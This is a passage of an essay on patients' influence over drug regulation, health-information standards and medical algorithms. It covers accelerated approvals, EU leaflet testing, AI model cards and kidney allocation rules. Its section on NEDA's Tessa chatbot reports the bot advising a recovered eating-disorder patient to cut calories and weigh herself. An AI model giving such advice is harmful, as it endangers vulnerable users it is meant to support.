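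The two results divided the activists. Harrington, Barr and others had left ACT UP's New York chapter to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). TAG now suspected that accelerated approval was encouraging companies to keep producing mediocre drugs like AZT and then neglect the follow-up trials. The dispute was sharpest in 1994, over saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, was preparing to seek accelerated approval with a single 24-week study. TAG asked for a simple trial with as many as 5,000 participants to find out whether the new drugs prevented illness and death. In the meantime, other patients could get saquinavir through an access programme.

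Project Inform organised a national statement defending accelerated approval. Lein, who answered its telephone helpline, thought the New Yorkers had lost touch with people who needed a drug immediately. Many TAG members had HIV themselves, and they replied that hopeful early results had misled them before. More than 40 groups put their positions to the FDA's advisers that September. The agency kept accelerated approval and used it for saquinavir in December 1995.

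Later events partly supported each side. Protease inhibitors, taken with other drugs, made treatment far more effective, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, so a long delay to the whole class would have led to many more deaths. But patients absorbed only about 4 percent of the saquinavir in its original capsule, which made it one of the weaker drugs in the class. A rival company also showed that a trial could measure survival quickly. Its study of 1,090 people with advanced disease found in under a year that 4.8 percent of those taking ritonavir had died, compared with 8.4 percent of those on placebo.

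### Fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, changed what trials measure without asking for weaker evidence. In the early 1990s OMERACT, an international network of researchers, agreed on a core set of outcomes for arthritis trials. The set included pain, physical function, blood tests for inflammation, and counts of tender and swollen joints, but left out fatigue, which many doctors regarded as a vague by-product of the disease.

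OMERACT first invited patients to its conference in 2002. The eleven who came told the researchers that fatigue was among their worst symptoms. A team in Bristol led by Sarah Hewlett, a nurse and researcher, then interviewed 15 patients, who described an exhaustion unlike normal tiredness and said that doctors rarely dealt with it. Before the network could add fatigue to its recommendations, researchers had to show that questionnaires could measure it reliably and detect a change after treatment. In 2006 the conference agreed that trials should measure fatigue alongside the core set whenever possible.

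Researchers could then measure effects that joint counts would have missed. A 2016 Cochrane review of 32 trials found that biologic drugs, which block parts of the immune response, reduced fatigue only slightly to moderately. Hewlett's team later tested a group course in managing fatigue on 333 patients and found a modest benefit that lasted two years. OMERACT's recommendation does not bind drug companies or regulators, and the patients had no veto. They had influence because they knew something specialists had overlooked, and because sympathetic researchers did the slow work of turning it into a measurement.

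### The effect on enrolment and retention

These cases do not show how much patient involvement usually achieves, because historians and campaigners tend to write about the successes. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) is the best attempt at an average. It found 26 studies that compared recruitment or retention in trials with and without patient or public involvement.

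The main analysis pooled seven randomised studies. Involvement raised the odds that an invited patient would enrol by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 34 percent). If 100 of every 1,000 people approached would normally join, about 14 more would join with involvement, though the true figure could be from 1 to 30. This gain is small but useful, because only 56 percent of trials in one large British programme reached their original recruitment target.

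In these seven studies, patients mostly helped to write or deliver information for participants, for example by testing a leaflet. Nearly all the programmes also included other changes, such as professional graphic design, and these may account for some of the effect. The pooled result for retention came from only three randomised studies and was compatible with anything from a large harm to a large benefit.

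Involvement seemed to roughly triple the odds of enrolment when it included someone who had lived with the condition, as a patient or carer, and to have almost no effect otherwise. However, this comparison includes 12 non-randomised studies, all with a serious risk of bias or worse, and Crocker and colleagues call it exploratory. Results also varied enormously between studies. Church partners in Arizona devised their own way to recruit Mexican Americans, which worked far better than the researchers' methods, but recruiting African Americans with diabetes through churches in Michigan worked less well than recruiting through the health system. The Michigan researchers suspected that people did not want their congregation to know about their illness.

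The review found no study that tested how enrolment changes when patients help to choose a trial's question or design the trial. ACT UP and the arthritis patients did that kind of work, so the best numbers available are for a much weaker kind of involvement. Enrolment is also a narrow test of patient involvement, because a trial can fill up quickly and still measure the wrong thing.

### The Duchenne parents and eteplirsen

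Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that almost always affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they cannot make a protein called dystrophin. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens and die as young adults. In June 2014 Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, an American organisation founded by parents, gave the FDA a complete draft of guidance for companies developing Duchenne drugs, which it had written with doctors and researchers. No patient group had given the FDA a complete draft of guidance before.

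The draft dealt with the choice of endpoints, the natural course of the disease and the risks that families would accept. On risk, the organisation had evidence from a survey of 119 parents and other carers, who were willing to accept serious risks for a drug that slowed or stopped muscle weakness, even if it did not lengthen life. The FDA invited public comments, published its own draft a year later and issued the final version in 2018. FDA guidance is not binding, and the agency was free to rewrite the whole draft. But the parents had set the terms of the discussion, which the 700 people who wrote to the FDA about the pill's leaflet never managed to do.

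The families' next campaign, for the drug eteplirsen, was much more controversial. Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, helps muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13 percent of patients with suitable mutations. The main trial had 12 boys, all of whom took the drug after the first 24 weeks, so the company had to compare them with boys from earlier records. After about three and a half years of treatment, the treated boys' average dystrophin level was 0.93 percent of normal.

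More than 50 people, most of them in favour of eteplirsen, spoke at a public meeting of the FDA's advisers in April 2016. Parents described boys still walking at an age when they would have expected them to be in a wheelchair. The advisers voted seven to six that the dystrophin data did not justify accelerated approval. The agency's own reviewers also opposed it, and one of their leaders, Ellis Unger, called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". Janet Woodcock, head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled the reviewers, and the agency granted accelerated approval that September. The drug cost about $300,000 a year for a typical patient. The European Medicines Agency refused to approve it two years later.

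The FDA required a further trial to confirm the benefit, but that trial ran years late. Meanwhile the agency approved two similar Sarepta drugs for boys with other mutations, again because they raised dystrophin. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that the confirmatory trial for those two drugs had missed its main goal, an improvement in how fast boys climbed stairs. The company partly blamed disruption from the Covid-19 pandemic and said it would still ask the FDA for full approval.

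Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, did more direct harm. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's centre for such products, overruled his reviewers to grant it accelerated approval in 2023. A larger trial then missed its main goal, but in 2024 Marks overruled the staff again and extended the approval to most patients aged four and over. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA added a boxed warning and restricted Elevidys to patients who can still walk.

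Duchenne trials can measure how well patients function instead of relying on surrogate endpoints, though the small number of patients makes such trials difficult. In 2024 the FDA approved another drug, givinostat, after a placebo-controlled trial in 179 boys found that it slowed the loss of their ability to climb stairs.

### AMX0035 and the patients' reply

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerves that control movement, and most people with it die within two to five years of their first symptoms. In a six-month trial with 137 participants, those who took the drug AMX0035 declined about 2.3 points less than those on placebo on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities. Patient groups urged the FDA to approve it without waiting for a larger trial already under way.

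In March 2022 the FDA's advisers voted six to four that the evidence was not good enough. The agency took the unusual step of calling them back in September, when patients again pleaded for the drug and an executive of its maker, Amylyx, promised to withdraw it if the larger trial failed. This time they voted seven to two in favour. The FDA granted full approval later that month. It acknowledged that the drug might not work but judged the uncertainty acceptable in a fatal disease with few treatments.

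The larger trial followed 664 people for 48 weeks and found no benefit. Amylyx announced the result in March 2024 and said in April that it would take the drug off the market. By then the drug had been selling at a list price of about $158,000 a year, and sales in 2023 alone came to $381 million. The company kept its promise to withdraw the drug, but it had made that promise at a meeting, and the approval did not require it. Eteplirsen's approval did formally require its maker to confirm the benefit, but the drug stayed on sale for years while the trial ran late.

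Patients who campaigned for AMX0035 can fairly reply that they knew it might fail. The final answer on whether it worked came about 18 months after approval, too late for many who were ill in 2022. The drug appeared reasonably safe, and if it had worked, they would have lost time by waiting that they could not get back. To them, approving a useless drug was a smaller mistake than withholding a useful one. They were also taking the risk themselves, and it is hard to see why a healthy official should tolerate less of it on their behalf.

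This reply is convincing about risk but less so about evidence, because a patient's willingness to accept side effects cannot show that a drug works. The 119 Duchenne carers were asked to weigh risks against the benefit of a treatment that slowed the disease, but the dispute over eteplirsen was about whether that drug slowed it. The burden also falls partly on other people, including those who pay for the drug and future patients who need a reliable answer. The argument is weakest for a gene therapy such as Elevidys, because a patient cannot reverse the infusion and may be unable to receive a better treatment later.

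Since these approvals, American policy has tightened evidence requirements in some ways and loosened them in others. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and makes it easier to withdraw a drug when the company fails to complete the trial or the trial does not confirm the benefit. But in September 2025 the agency said that for some very rare genetic diseases, generally those with fewer than 1,000 American patients, one trial with no comparison group could be enough if other strong evidence supported it. Duchenne as a whole is too common to qualify. The FDA's 2026 rare-disease framework also leans toward looser requirements, and Doctors for America's objection to it is much like TAG's in 1994.

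## Standards for health information, from leaflets to chatbots

When the FDA put a leaflet in every packet of the pill in 1970, no rule required anyone to check first that women could understand it. The European Union now requires evidence that patients can understand the leaflet for a new medicine, and a regulator must keep the medicine off the market if the leaflet falls short. Most other standards for health information are voluntary. An organisation writes criteria, and producers of leaflets or websites can apply for its seal of approval. Standards for health information from AI systems are newer, and patients have been less involved in them.

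### How companies test a leaflet on readers

The *Labelling and Package Leaflet* rules in the EU directive on medicines require that a leaflet "reflect the results of consultations with target patient groups" so that it is legible, clear and easy to use. This has applied to every new authorisation since 30 October 2005. The company sends the results to the regulator with its application. According to the European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006), regulators want evidence that likely readers can find the relevant information, interpret it and describe how they would act on it.

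The law does not prescribe a method, but a Commission guideline from 2009, which Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), has republished, sets out the usual one. Suppose a company has drafted a leaflet for a new blood-pressure tablet:

1. The company writes 12 to 15 questions on the points that matter most for safe use, such as what to do about a missed dose. The wording must differ from the leaflet's, so that readers cannot answer by matching phrases.
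2. An interviewer tries the questions on three to six people to see whether they work.
3. Ten new people read a full-colour copy of the leaflet. The interviewer asks each of them the questions in random order, for no more than 45 minutes, and they answer in their own words.
4. If they do well enough, another ten people take the same test.

The target is for 90 percent of readers to find each piece of information and for 90 percent of those to show they understand it. That works out to 81 percent, so at least 16 of the 20 readers must get each question right. The company cannot average the results across questions, so the leaflet fails if all 20 readers know how to take the tablet but only 15 can say which side effect needs an urgent call to a doctor. The company then rewrites the weak passage and tests the new version on people who have not seen the old one.

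Twenty readers is a small sample. If only 70 percent of all patients could answer a question, a group of 20 would still pass it about a quarter of the time by luck. The ban on averaging partly compensates, because a generally poor leaflet would have to pass many questions by luck. The choice of readers also makes the test harder to pass, because the guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists and recommends that companies include people who find written information difficult.

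These readers' mistakes can force a company to rewrite a leaflet, but the readers do not choose what it covers. Its content must match the official product summary, and its layout follows a standard template. The readers don't need to have the disease, as long as they can imagine needing the medicine. The guideline suggests that patient associations could help design the test, but companies don't have to ask them.

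Companies can also avoid a full test by proposing another method or relying on results for a similar leaflet. Testing in one language is normally enough, so many Europeans read a translation that nobody has tested. RAPS's *European Commission Recommends Changes to SmPC* describes a Commission review of leaflets, which found that plain wording could get lost in translation and that leaflets were still too long. The European Patients' Forum (2025), an alliance of patient organisations, has asked for a short section of key information in plain language, which would change the template.

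Patient organisations have two more direct roles. According to the Pink Sheet's *EU patient groups to review package leaflets for new medicines*, the European Medicines Agency now lets them review leaflets when it first authorises a medicine, rather than only at the five-year renewal. They also have a narrow power to require a company to supply a leaflet in a format suitable for blind and partially sighted people.

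The EU has just replaced the directive. The European Parliament approved the new law on 25 November 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February kept the duty to consult patients about leaflets and the regulator's duty to refuse a medicine whose leaflet does not comply. It also allowed member states to switch to electronic leaflets, but only after consulting patients, who would keep a right to a free printed copy. In *Better shortage prevention and timelier access to medicines*, the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed a further limit that stops the Commission from abolishing paper leaflets across the whole EU. In Britain, a separate regulation, *Package leaflets*, makes the company responsible for consulting patients.

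### Voluntary standards and why some lapsed

No regulator approves a charity's booklet on endometriosis or a website about back pain before the public sees it. In the late 1990s a team at Oxford University, with money from the British Library and the National Health Service (NHS), developed a questionnaire called DISCERN for judging such material. It has 15 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, followed by an overall rating. Eight questions are about reliability, such as whether the publication names its sources, and seven are about treatment choices, such as whether it explains what would happen without treatment.

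A panel of specialists in consumer health information drafted the questions in the DISCERN questionnaire. The team asked 15 information providers and 13 members of self-help groups to try them on leaflets from national self-help organisations. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for the expert panel, 0.40 for the information providers and 0.23 for the self-help group members. So patients using DISCERN often rated the same leaflet differently. DISCERN also cannot establish whether a leaflet is correct, because a rater can see that it cites a source without knowing whether the source is reliable. Anyone can use the questionnaire, but nobody enforces it, so a publisher faces no penalty for a low score.

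The HONcode, a code of conduct for medical websites, added inspections. The Health On the Net Foundation, a non-profit in Geneva, launched it in 1996. The code had eight principles, including that sites should state their authors' qualifications, support their claims with evidence, disclose their funding and separate advertising from editorial content. The foundation's reviewers checked sites that applied and rechecked them later. Sites that passed could display a seal linked to their certificate, and thousands did.

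The foundation's only real sanction was to take the seal away, which mattered only if readers looked for it. The foundation closed in December 2022, and all its checks ended. A reader who finds the logo on an old page can't tell from it whether the site meets the code.

England's health department tried a more formal scheme, the Information Standard, in 2009. It certified the organisation that produced the information, not each leaflet. Outside certification bodies audited charities, hospitals and companies to check that they used a documented process, drew on good evidence and involved the intended readers. NHS England later took over the scheme, then stopped certifying producers in 2019 and left them to apply quality principles themselves.

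The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British membership body for people who produce health information, launched a replacement called the PIF TICK in 2020. PIF assesses applicants against ten criteria, which include involving patients and measuring the information's effect, and reviews members every year. The scheme is less independent than the one it replaced, since PIF depends on fees from the kind of organisation it certifies, but it has continued despite the government's loss of interest.

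HONcode and the Information Standard both ended when a single sponsor closed or withdrew, and no patient organisation had the power to keep either going. The EU's leaflet test does not depend on a sponsor in this way, because the law requires companies to carry it out and the regulator has to enforce that duty.

### Whether involving patients improves information

*Methods of consumer involvement in developing healthcare policy and research, clinical practice guidelines and patient information material* (Nilsen and colleagues, 2006), a review for the Cochrane network, looked for randomised trials of patient involvement and found only six, with 2,123 participants in total. It concluded, with moderate confidence, that involving patients makes information more relevant, readable and understandable without making readers more anxious, and that patients could also learn more from it.

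The effect on anxiety matters because doctors had opposed the pill's leaflet for fear of alarming women. However, only two of the six trials dealt with ordinary patient information. The evidence was weaker for consent forms, where input from potential trial participants seemed to make little or no difference to understanding. Participants may have less room to improve these forms, which must include much legal and scientific detail regardless of their input. Overall, the evidence shows that one thing a seal such as the PIF TICK requires is probably worth doing, but not that the seal leads to better health.

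### The US disclosure rule for predictive tools

Hospitals now use software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or return soon after discharge. In the United States, much of it is built into electronic health record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, part of the US health department, certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary in principle, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software is used by more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based doctors.

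In January 2024 the office, in a rule by ONC (2024), as it calls itself, revised the certification criteria for software that supports medical decisions. From January 2025, developers had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied with certified software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on medical AI, lists what these "model cards" covered:

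- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, the patients it was for, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

Developers also had to manage the tools' risks, but they owed the disclosures to users of the software, such as doctors and hospital staff. A patient whom the sepsis tool had wrongly scored as low-risk had no right to see the model card. The rule protected patients only if someone at the hospital read the card on their behalf.

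ONC has abolished the model card requirement. It first proposed this as part of a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, gives two of the reasons: nobody had shown that the cards were useful in care, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. ONC issued its final rule on 26 October 2026 and cut only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The rule still removed the model card requirement and the duty to manage risks, both of which end on 28 December.

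The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the health department expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion. Software companies were pleased with much of it. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said the office had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention the model cards.

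The point about clinicians is fair, since a busy doctor is unlikely to study 31 facts before acting on an alert. But some commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. A patient on one of these teams could have used a card to ask whether the tool had been tested on people like her. Hospitals will now have to ask for the information in their own contracts, and small ones may lack the bargaining power to get it. The FDA fills only part of the gap, because many of these tools fall outside its review of medical devices.

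### The Light Collective's seven rights

Patients had little part in writing the model-card rule, and some of them wrote their own standard. Andrea Downing, who carries a gene mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, had relied on Facebook groups for support. In 2018 she found that outsiders could get into such groups and misuse their members' data. She then co-founded the Light Collective, a patient-led non-profit. In an interview with Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, she said that the organisers of some early codes of conduct for health AI had refused to let the group take part. Later she was often the only patient on a panel, and she felt she couldn't speak for everybody.

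In March 2024 the group published a list of seven rights. Most of its co-authors were people of colour who represented organisations in their own communities. The rights are:

1. *Patient-led governance*: patients help to write the rules for how developers design AI and how health services use it.
2. *Independent duty to patients*: those who govern health AI owe a duty to patients that commercial interests do not override.
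3. *Transparency*: patients know when AI is part of their care and how it affects them.
4. *Self-determination*: patients can make their own choices about AI in their care.
5. *Identity, security and privacy*: patients' data and identities stay protected.
6. *Right of action*: patients have a remedy when somebody violates their rights.
7. *Shared benefit*: patients share in the gains from technology that uses their data.

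The list goes well beyond the federal rule, which gave patients neither the information nor a remedy. It is also much harder to check, because a regulator can confirm whether a developer has disclosed 31 facts, but "shared benefit" would need a definition before anyone could tell whether a hospital had provided it. The STANDING Together standards, which cover the data behind medical AI, are narrower and easier to apply.

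Downing told Tradeoffs that success would mean making the rights legally binding or standard practice for developers, but admitted she did not know exactly how to achieve that. As signs of adoption, she said that the Health AI Partnership, a group based at Duke University, had asked to work with the Light Collective, and that the National Academy of Medicine had given the collective a place in a working group with federal agencies, health systems and developers. In 2025 the academy published a code of conduct that includes a commitment to engage people affected by health AI. This commitment is close to part of the first right, but the code is voluntary, so patients cannot enforce it.

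### Tessa

A chatbot can give harmful advice even when a patient charity offers it and researchers have tested an earlier version. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a telephone and online helpline for more than 20 years. In March 2023, shortly after the helpline's staff voted to form a union, NEDA told them the helpline would close. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa.

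Researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a short course on body image using answers they had written in advance. In a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa worried slightly less about weight and shape after three and six months than those on a waiting list. This was good evidence by a normal standard for health information.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. Such advice is common in weight-loss programmes but can be dangerous for someone with anorexia. When Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram, a NEDA official called her account a lie, then deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, got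 similar answers. NEDA took Tessa offline within about a day of Maxwell's post.

After the trial, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added generative AI to its system, so the chatbot could produce answers that the researchers never wrote. Users in 2023 were therefore talking to a different product from the one in the trial. NEDA said it had not agreed to the change, while Cass said its contract allowed it. The EU's leaflet rules require, in principle, a new consultation whenever a company significantly changes a leaflet, but no comparable requirement applied to Tessa.

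NEDA said that more than 2,500 people had used the chatbot without any sign of such advice. Perhaps few had received it, but a person who is ill may not recognise calorie-counting as bad advice, because the illness makes it attractive. Maxwell did recognise it, and she had followers who would spread the news. She had no seat at NEDA and succeeded through publicity, much as the women at the 1970 pill hearings did. She succeeded after the chatbot was in use, when nobody could be sure how many people it had harmed.

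### Standards for chatbot answers

A leaflet has one text, so 20 readers can test all its main points. A chatbot's answer depends on how a person asks, so any test can cover only a sample of conversations. The developer may also replace the underlying model within months.

The largest such sample so far, HealthBench, leaves patients out. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released it in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria from 262 doctors for marking a model's replies. This is large-scale proxy participation, and it has a clear advantage over DISCERN because doctors can judge whether an answer is medically correct. However, HealthBench cannot show whether a frightened parent would understand the answer and do the right thing.

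*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. When researchers gave the descriptions straight to language models, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and others missed the correct suggestion in the conversation. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a test of the models alone would have missed the gap between their results and their users' results, which is the kind of problem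 leaflet testing is meant to catch.

Researchers have at least agreed on how to report studies of chatbots that give health advice. CHART, a 2025 checklist for these studies, has 12 main items, including the exact model and the wording of the questions. More than 500 people took part in the consultation. The checklist makes studies easier to compare, but it does not set a pass mark for a chatbot.

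Someone would still have to decide what counts as a good enough answer. *Towards a Multi-Stakeholder process for developing responsible AI governance in consumer health* (2024) draws on a four-month process with nearly 200 participants, and recommends starting with a new body to represent patients, the Health AI Consumer Consortium. The proposal avoids the usual process, in which developers or doctors write the criteria and then ask patients to comment. But experts made the proposal, and a consortium would need money and a way to make developers listen. If fees from chatbot companies funded it, it would have the same problem as PIF, and its members would be far richer.

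## Patient seats at regulators and in the design of medical algorithms

Medicines regulators have power over companies, and since the early 1990s they have given patients regular roles in regulatory work. Some patients vote on whether a drug should reach the market, while others describe their symptoms to officials, who mostly record what they hear. Patients have also helped to write a few medical algorithms. In the best-documented case, they spent about ten years arguing with surgeons and statisticians over the formula used to decide who gets a donated kidney.

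### Patient representatives at the FDA

The FDA first gave a patient representative a seat in 1991, on its advisory committee for AIDS drugs. It now has about 200 representatives, who are patients or carers with experience of a particular disease. They apply for the role, and the agency trains them and checks whether they have financial ties to the companies involved. Members of the public who speak at committee meetings do not have to pass that check.

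On drug committees, the patient representative normally sits and votes alongside the scientists. On device panels, the representative can question the manufacturer but has no vote. Both kinds of committee only advise the FDA. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency approved drugs after 97 percent of favourable committee votes and 33 percent of unfavourable ones, including the vote on eteplirsen. These figures are for whole committees, so they don't measure the influence of the single patient representative on each.

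The representatives also depend on the FDA to call a meeting. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the agency would limit company employees' membership of advisory committees and give priority to patients and carers. Five months later George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. That would eliminate many of the meetings where patients could use the seats Makary's policy would give them.

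### Meetings about a single disease

In a 2012 agreement with drug companies about the fees that help pay for its reviews, the FDA promised at least 20 public meetings on particular diseases over five years, and it held 24. A few patients open each meeting by describing their worst symptoms and daily life, and later they discuss the treatments they have tried. Others in the audience answer polling questions and add their own experience. FDA staff ask questions but do not debate policy, and nobody votes. The agency then publishes a summary called a "Voice of the Patient" report. Patient organisations have since run many similar meetings.

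It is hard to tell what the reports change. A 2016 law requires the FDA to state, when it approves a drug, what evidence about patients' experience it considered, but reviewers can consider a report and still reach the decision they would have reached without it.

Labels are a stricter test, because a company may claim on a label only what a trial has measured. About 24 percent of the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2010 had labels that included patients' own reports of their symptoms or abilities, compared with 16.5 percent from 2011 to 2015. Most of the disease meetings came too late to influence those trials, so the fall does not show that the meetings failed. It does suggest that hearing about a symptom is easier than getting it measured in trials. As the arthritis researchers found with fatigue, somebody has to build a reliable measure and persuade companies to use it. The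 Duchenne parents moved faster because they brought draft guidance on how to run the trials.

Patients' views clearly affected one approval, that of the Maestro system, an implant that reduces appetite by sending electrical signals to a nerve between the brain and the stomach. In its main trial, people with a working implant lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the comparison group, short of the 10-point target. The FDA had funded a survey of people with obesity about what risks they would accept for a given weight loss. When it approved Maestro in January 2015, it cited the survey's finding that some patients would accept the implant's risks for a benefit of that size. These patients had influence without a seat at the agency because the FDA had asked them a question whose answer it could use directly in its decision.

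### The FDA's patient committee and AI devices

The FDA created the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee in 2015. Its nine voting members are patients, carers and people from patient organisations. The committee advises on general questions about medical devices, not on whether to approve a particular one. Its first meeting, in 2017, was about patients' part in device trials, and the FDA issued guidance on the subject in 2022.

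In October 2020 the FDA's Patient Engagement Advisory Committee discussed AI. According to the FDA's *Patient Engagement Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2020), members were to advise on the data the software learns from, the information patients receive about a device, and what makes patients trust it. Members did not need a technical background. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) introduced AI with the example of film recommendations on streaming services. The chair, Paul Conway of the American Association of Kidney Patients, expected AI to transform care. Jercich reports in *FDA highlights the need to address bias in AI* that officials stressed that developers need to train their systems on data from a diverse range of people.

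In its plan for AI devices, published three months later, the agency drew on the meeting and promised a public workshop on transparency. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance advising manufacturers to say on the label that a device uses AI and to explain how. The patients had discussed roughly the same thing more than four years earlier, but guidance does not bind companies.

The committee's discussion of training data had less visible effect. A later review of 692 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 2023 found that only 3.6 percent of the public summaries included the race or ethnicity of the test subjects. Companies may have given the agency more detail in private, but a Black patient still cannot find out from most of these summaries whether a skin-cancer detector works on people like her.

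The FDA has since set up another panel for such questions, the Digital Health Advisory Committee. Pink Sheet's *Outside Intelligence About Artificial Intelligence* reported its launch. The committee covers machine learning, wearable devices and virtual reality. Most of its members are specialists, though patients can speak at its public sessions. It discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and AI for mental health a year later. The all-patient committee is no longer the FDA's main source of outside advice on AI, and neither committee can keep a device off the market.

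### Patients at the European Medicines Agency

European law gives patients more secure seats. Two representatives of patients' organisations sit on the European Medicines Agency's management board, alongside officials from every member state. The board controls the agency's budget and work programme but does not evaluate medicines. Patients are also voting members of the committees on rare-disease medicines, children's medicines, gene and cell therapies, and drug safety. The safety committee held the public hearing on valproate, so a patient representative helped weigh the mothers' testimony.

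The committee that recommends whether to approve a medicine has had no patient members. It can invite patients to comment on particular drugs, and the agency consults them when a company asks for advice on planning a trial. Agency staff reviewed this advice for 2017 to 2020 and concluded that patients' comments had led to changes in about one in five cases. That is a respectable rate, though the staff were assessing their own programme. Patients are likely to have more effect at this stage than at approval, because the company can still change the trial.

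The European Commission's 2023 proposal for the EU's new medicines law would have given patients seats on the main approval committee. It would also have abolished the separate committees on rare diseases, children's medicines, and gene and cell therapies, where patients already had votes. The exchange would favour patients if the main committee listened to them, because that committee makes the decision that matters most to a company. But a representative of all patients would have to cover far more diseases than a member of a specialist committee.

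### The life-years proposal for donated kidneys

An algorithm gives patients something more specific to argue about than a general policy, because a change in its rules can move a particular person up or down a list. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. When a deceased donor has not chosen a recipient, software ranks the candidates using rules based on blood type, distance, waiting time and other factors. The rules are public, and because people wrote them, the system is much simpler than one that learns patterns from data. *Voices in the Code*, by the scholar David Robinson, describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the rules between 2004 and 2014.

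The old rules relied heavily on waiting time, which seemed fair, but a young donor's kidney could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young recipient could get an old kidney and soon need another. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that ran the system for the government, began a full review. *Organ network reviews kidney allocation policies* (Robeznieks, 2005) reported that the review panel heard from kidney recipients and people still waiting.

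The first major proposal, in 2007, was to rank candidates by "life years from transplant". For each person, the software would estimate years of survival with the new kidney and subtract the estimated years of survival on dialysis. Suppose a woman of 30 would probably live 25 years with a kidney and 12 on dialysis, and a man of 60 would probably live 11 years with it and 6 without. She would gain 13 years and he would gain 5, so she would get the kidney. Allocating every kidney this way would maximize the total number of years gained.

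UNOS presented the idea in February 2007 to hundreds of people at an airport hotel in Dallas, among them nurses, surgeons, living donors and transplant recipients. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) transcribes a panel discussion in which Robinson recounts the meeting. An independent registry that analysed the transplant system had simulated the proposal and charted the results. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 percent, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

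Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, spoke at lunch. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, and he was only now close to needing dialysis. He said that under the new formula he would lose his chance of a transplant because he had managed to postpone needing one.

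His argument is strong but not conclusive. A younger patient could reply that Grawe had already had 54 years of life, and that she wanted the same. The formula's supporters could add that people would die sooner if kidneys went where they did less good. But other critics noted that the formula favoured people who were already healthier. These people tended to be richer and whiter and to have had better medical care, so the system would reward them for advantages they already had.

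UNOS dropped the proposal, partly because of objections like Grawe's. Its next plan, published in 2011, would have left each age group's chances roughly as they were and changed who got which kidney. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) explains that the best 20 percent of kidneys would have gone to the candidates likely to live longest, and the rest mainly to people within 15 years of the donor's age. Many people could have accepted this plan, but federal officials said it used age so explicitly that it would violate the Age Discrimination Act.

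### The 2014 kidney rules and their results

UNOS's board approved a compromise in June 2013, which took effect in December 2014. It gives each kidney a score for how long it is likely to last, and each adult candidate a score for how long they are likely to live after a transplant. The candidate's score depends on age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The best 20 percent of kidneys go first to the 20 percent of candidates with the best scores. Waiting time still counts most in distributing the rest, and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney get extra priority. Age matters less than it would have under either earlier plan.

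Waiting time also now starts on the first day of dialysis, even if a patient joins the list years later. Under the old rules, it started when a doctor put the patient on the list, so people with good access to specialists began earlier. The change particularly helped Black patients, who often joined the list late and have kidney failure at three to four times the rate of white patients.

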